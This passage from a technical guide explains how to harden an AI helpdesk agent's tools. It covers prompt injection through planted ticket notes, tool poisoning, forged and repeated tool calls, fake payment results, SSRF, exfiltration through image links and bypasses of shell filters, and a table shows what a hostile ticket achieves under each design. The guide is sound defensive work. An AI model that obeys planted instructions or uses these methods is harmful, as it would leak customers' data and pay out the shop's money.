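    require(item.customer_id == ticket.customer_id)
    require(not item.refunded)

    return drafts.create(
        owner=ctx.token.sub, ticket=ticket.id, item=item.id,
        amount=item.price_paid, reason=reason)
```

The amount comes from the shop's own record of what the customer paid, and the refund goes back to the card that paid it.

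A check is weak if the model supplies the value that the server checks against. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) protects an airline ticket cancellation tool by adding a `user_id` argument and comparing it with the ticket's owner. This catches honest mistakes, but the model fills in both arguments, so a call that uses another passenger's ticket number and user ID from a planted note would pass.

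The helpdesk's check also depends on each ticket being linked to the right account. If a stranger could open a ticket on someone's account by typing that person's email address into the contact form, every tool would work on that account for the stranger. Meta's support assistant failed in a similar way. The shop should link a ticket to an account only if the sender signed in or confirmed the address. Otherwise, the tools should return no customer.

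The program should also start each ticket with an empty context. Otherwise a note in the first ticket could still influence the model during the tenth, when the tools serve a different customer.

### Types, ranges and destinations

The server can restrict the remaining arguments. `reason` must be "late", "broken", "wrong item" or "other". `tag` must come from a fixed list, and `text` must be plain text of at most 1,500 characters.

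Types alone do not make a value safe, because a file path, a web address and a database query can all be strings. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports on ToFu, a program that tests whether MCP tools respect the limits in their descriptions. If a tool is described as reading only one folder, ToFu requests a file outside that folder. A faulty tool returns the file without crashing, so a test that looks for crashes can miss the fault.

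A tool like `fetch_url` has a similar problem. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested one on a public document-processing server by giving it the internal address where Amazon's cloud machines obtain their credentials. The response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison address, which suggests that the server tried to reach the internal address. The test retrieved nothing, so it did not show that the server would have returned credentials. The maintainer fixed the tool by restricting it to a list of approved domains.

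The helpdesk's `get_delivery_status` is stricter because the server builds the courier's URL from the stored order, so the model cannot supply one. A service that must accept URLs needs more than a list of approved sites, because an approved site may redirect to an internal one. Model Context Protocol discusses this danger for agent programs that look up login servers, and recommends checking every redirect and sending outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

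`reply_to_ticket` always sends the reply to the ticket's verified address. If the agent also has to contact couriers, the model could choose from named destinations such as `courier_claims`, while the server stores the real addresses.

### State handles

`draft_refund` returns a draft ID, which the model later passes to `commit_refund`. The ID is a state handle, like the shopping-cart ID in the MCP example, so having it must not be enough to authorize a caller to use the draft.

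The Model Context Protocol recommends tying handles to the user, making them random, and letting them expire. The helpdesk should also store the ticket number with each draft, since one employee works on many tickets. Otherwise, a note in one ticket could make the agent commit a draft left over from another. The commit still needs the employee's approval or a match with the employee's recorded request.

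### Limiting and reversing what the agent does

Reading and writing should require separate scopes. An agent that sorts tickets can then hold a token for only `list_orders` and `tag_ticket`, so a planted note cannot make it pay a refund.

For an agent that does pay refunds, the shop could allow $100 per refund without approval, $150 per customer each month and $500 per agent each day. The daily limit matters because an attacker with several accounts can stay below the customer limit on each one. The server has to check the day's total and reserve the money in one step. Otherwise, if the agent had already paid out $400, two simultaneous requests for $100 could both be approved, bringing the total to $600. Reads need limits too, such as sixty lookups an hour, because an agent can open records much faster than a person can. An attacker can use up these limits, in which case legitimate refunds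 have to wait for an employee.

Requests should be safe to repeat. Suppose the orders API pays a refund but the connection fails before the agent receives the reply, so the agent may try again. If the server stores the result with the draft ID, it can return that result the second time without paying again. Many APIs use an idempotency key for this, a unique value that the caller attaches to a request so the service can recognize a repeat. The model should not choose the key, because it might generate a new one for each attempt. `commit_refund` must also check again that nobody has refunded the item, since the agent may have created two drafts for the same mug.

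The shop can also delay an action to give the employee time to cancel it. It might hold refunds for an hour and replies for ten minutes, and list both on the employee's screen. This helps only if the employee looks at the list. Delays work better for payments than for data, because the shop may be able to recover a payment later but can't make a customer's leaked address private again.

The server should record both the person and the agent for every call, including the ones it refuses:

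```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z",
  "user": "employee-117",
  "agent": "helpdesk-agent",
  "ticket": 3021,
  "model_turn": "turn-58",
  "tool": "commit_refund",
  "arguments": { "draft_id": "rd_k7Qz81mW" },
  "decision": "allowed",
  "amount": "40.00"
}
```

The user and agent come from the token, never from the model. Separate fields also make log injection harder. In this attack, hostile text uses line breaks to imitate additional log entries. ToFu found log injection among other faults.

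### What the tools return

The old `get_customer` returned everything the shop stored, including the customer's phone number, date of birth and staff notes. An agent needs little of this to answer a question about a broken mug. The new `list_orders` returns only what a refund requires, and puts anything that a person typed in a separate place:

```json
{
  "order_id": 5082,
  "delivery_status": "delivered",
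  "items": [
    { "item_id": 91, "product": "Mug",
      "price_paid": "40.00", "refunded": false }
  ],
  "free_text": [
    { "author": "customer", "field": "gift_message",
      "text": "Happy birthday, Sam!" }
  ]
}
```

The server sets `author` from its own records, since a customer can write "note from the shop" in a gift message. A program like FIDES can use the `author` label to keep the text away from the planning model, but in an ordinary agent the model may ignore the label. Leaving the gift message out is safer, and the agent doesn't need it to issue a refund.

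Text from outsiders often reaches agents through systems that look internal. Sentry collects error reports from websites, and developers let coding agents read them through an MCP server. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes how the security firm Tenet submitted false reports using an identifier that websites publish. An agent investigating one could follow the instructions inside it and run a command on the developer's computer. Tenet says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code. Sentry added a content filter, but it could also explicitly label the message as text from an anonymous sender, so that the agent's program could check the label.

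The agent's output can also leak data. EchoLeak sent data out through an image that the employee's browser loaded automatically. The helpdesk's screen should display this output as plain text, with no images or link previews, because a preview also sends a request to the linked address. `reply_to_ticket` should reject links unless they come from the shop's own templates.

### Tool descriptions and error messages

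The model reads every tool's name and description before it makes a call, so whoever writes a description can use it to give the model instructions. This attack is known as tool poisoning. *MCPTox* (2025) distinguishes it from injections in a tool's results, which reach the model only after it has used the tool.

Suppose the shop connects the agent to a courier's MCP server, and the description of `track_parcel` includes a rule that staff must refund the whole order before tracking a late parcel. The model may then call the shop's refund tool without calling `track_parcel` at all. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested poisoned descriptions like this, where one tool's description leads the model to call another tool. More capable models completed more tasks but were not necessarily more secure.

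The courier can also change a description after the shop has approved it. If the shop uses the courier's server, it should review the descriptions, store its own copy and disconnect the server if they change. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly proposes vetting each tool before an agent may use it and then authorizing each call in the context of the task. The redesigned helpdesk avoids the problem because its own server contacts the courier and returns one of a few fixed statuses, so the courier's descriptions never reach the model.

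*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes adding security guidance to tool descriptions. This may prevent some mistakes, but the guidance can't stop an attacker who calls the server directly, and a misled model may not follow it.

Error messages enter the agent's context like other results. If the server replies "No product called X" and X came from a ticket, the stranger's words appear to come from the server. The server should instead use fixed messages, such as "This item is not on the ticket's account". It should give the same message when an item doesn't exist, so that nobody can use the difference to discover valid item numbers. The messages still need to explain what went wrong so that the agent can choose a permitted action.

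### Which calls to accept

The agent's program should execute a tool call only if it matches one in the model's recorded output. This blocks the forged calls in CoreBreak. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) also reports that Vercel now offers optional signed approvals and rechecks a tool's inputs before resuming paused work.

A recorded call can still come from an attacker. In an attack that ToFu's developers call "Repeat-After-Me", the attacker supplies text formatted as a tool call and asks the model to repeat it. The surrounding program then treats the repeated text as a real call. Divya reports that the researchers reproduced this attack in six agent frameworks. Checking the record would not catch it, because the text did come from the model.

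The record of earlier results may also be false. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an attack on a fictional travel agent that books a flight only after a successful payment. The attacker puts a false payment result into the conversation, and the agent books the flight. The booking service can prevent this by looking up the transaction itself. Likewise, if the shop refunds some items only after they are returned, `commit_refund` has to check the warehouse's records for the returned parcel rather than rely on the conversation.

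The orders API should repeat the wrapper's checks on the employee, the customer and the limits. Back-office scripts and the ordinary refund button call that API directly, and a later tool might bypass the wrapper by accident, as Phoenix's did. The wrapper should also stop using the old key and instead exchange the employee's token for one that the orders API accepts.

### One hostile ticket in both designs

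Suppose a customer buys a $40 mug and a $90 kettle, then opens a ticket saying the mug arrived broken. An employee tells the agent only to deal with the ticket. The ticket also contains a planted note with several instructions for the agent, and the model follows all of them.

| Planted instruction | First wrapper | Redesigned wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer | Returns the full record | Has no argument for a customer |
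| Email that record to an outside address | Sends it | Has no argument for a recipient |
| Put private data in an image address | The employee's browser may send the data out | Rejects the address and loads no images |
| Refund another customer's $900 order | Pays | Refuses, because the order is not on the ticket's account |
| Refund the mug twice | May pay twice | Pays once |
| Delete the other customer's account | Deletes it | Has no such tool |
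| Refund the kettle, which is not broken | Pays | Pays, because $90 is within the limit |
| Promise the customer a $500 voucher | Sends the promise | Sends the promise, unless the employee cancels it in time |

The last two instructions still work. If the employee had selected the mug on the ticket screen, the commit step would compare it with the kettle and catch the wrong refund. Otherwise the customer gets back what they paid for the kettle and keeps it. The daily limit caps such losses across all tickets. Prepared replies would stop the voucher promise, but the agent could then answer fewer questions. Neither design lets the shop verify that the mug was really broken.

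### Flaws in existing MCP servers

Strangers may be able to attack the wrapper itself. Several surveys have looked for faults in MCP servers, using very different samples.

| Survey | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Code of 6,137 servers | 46.4% with authorization missing, cached or reused |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, July 2026 | 68 reportable flaws |
| ToFu, as reported by Divya | 273 open-source servers with 3,405 tools | 253 flaws, affecting 343 tools on 118 servers |
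| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) | 119 live servers that use OAuth | At least one authentication flaw in every server |
| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) | 119 entries in a public register of software flaws | 24 confirmed MCP flaws, most of them critical or high severity |

Most of the confirmed flaws in the last survey let an attacker run commands on the server or read files outside the permitted folder. Both kinds of flaw are much older than MCP. One of the flaws Padilla describes was ordinary SQL injection in a document search tool.

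Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, though some of these used API keys or fixed tokens instead. The study excluded servers that rejected its first requests with an authentication error, so the share among all servers is probably lower. One scan found 464 servers, 106 of which offered tools without requiring any credential. In the scans, Padilla also identified 687 tools that appeared, mainly from their names and descriptions, to run commands on the server without authentication.

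Padilla worked alone and has not yet measured how often the automated tests are wrong. ToFu tested tools against their stated limits and did not confirm that an attacker could exploit every installation. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of a particular server's risk, but the shop still has reason to test its own wrapper with hostile arguments, especially if it generated the code automatically.

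### What narrow tools cost

Narrower tools and stricter checks could prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. Hong and colleagues tested this on three versions of a GPT-5 assistant for medical records. The first could send any GET or POST request (the general web commands for reading and submitting data). The second had eight tools, one for each operation, and the third had the same eight tools with 23 rules enforced in code.

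| Tools | Broke a rule, 300 ordinary tasks | Broke a rule, 50 adversarial tasks | Completed, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 39% | 78% | 64% |
| Eight narrow tools | 23% | 62% | 59% |
| Eight narrow tools with checks | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The zeros are guaranteed, because the code rejects any call that breaks one of the tested rules. The completion rates are more informative. Narrow tools without checks did slightly worse than general requests, while narrow tools with checks did better than both. Their three-point lead over general requests could easily be chance, but their eight-point lead over unchecked narrow tools probably isn't. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks helped because each refusal explained the problem, so the agent could try again.

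Models wrote most of the rules, so the figures measure broken rules, not harm to patients. The researchers judged that code could enforce 74% of the rules across this test and two others, one with an airline agent and one with a car's voice assistant. Most of these needed only a simple check on a tool's arguments. Code could not enforce rules about tone or rules against making up facts.

The eight tools covered everything the medical tasks required, but a shop cannot predict every request. Somebody also has to write, test and maintain each tool.

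### The case for general tools

Suppose a manager asks which products arrive broken most often from each warehouse. The helpdesk has no tool for this, and writing one for every such question would be impractical. An agent that can write and run code could answer it in a minute. The code could process 10,000 orders and return ten lines, so the model would never read the customers' messages. Fetching the orders one by one through narrow tools would be slower and would put far more untrusted text into the model's context.

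The code should run where it can do little harm. For the manager's question, the shop could provide a sandbox with no network connection, no credentials, and a read-only copy of the orders without names, addresses or free text. Bad code could then return wrong statistics, but it could not change an order or send a customer's address to anyone. Twilio similarly recommends a read-only database account limited to the necessary tables and a sandbox for any code the model writes.

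Filtering the text of each command is a poor substitute for a sandbox. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI got past the command filters in ten of the eleven agents it examined. The filters inspected each command as written, but the shell (the program that runs commands) rewrites parts of a command before running it, so a command that passed the filter could still delete files.

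When the code has to make a change outside the sandbox, such as refunding everyone who bought a faulty kettle, it should call `draft_refund` and `commit_refund` through the wrapper, under the same rules as any other call. The spending limits matter even more here, because a loop can request a thousand refunds before anyone notices. If a recall exceeds the daily limit, a manager would need to approve the list of orders and a higher total.
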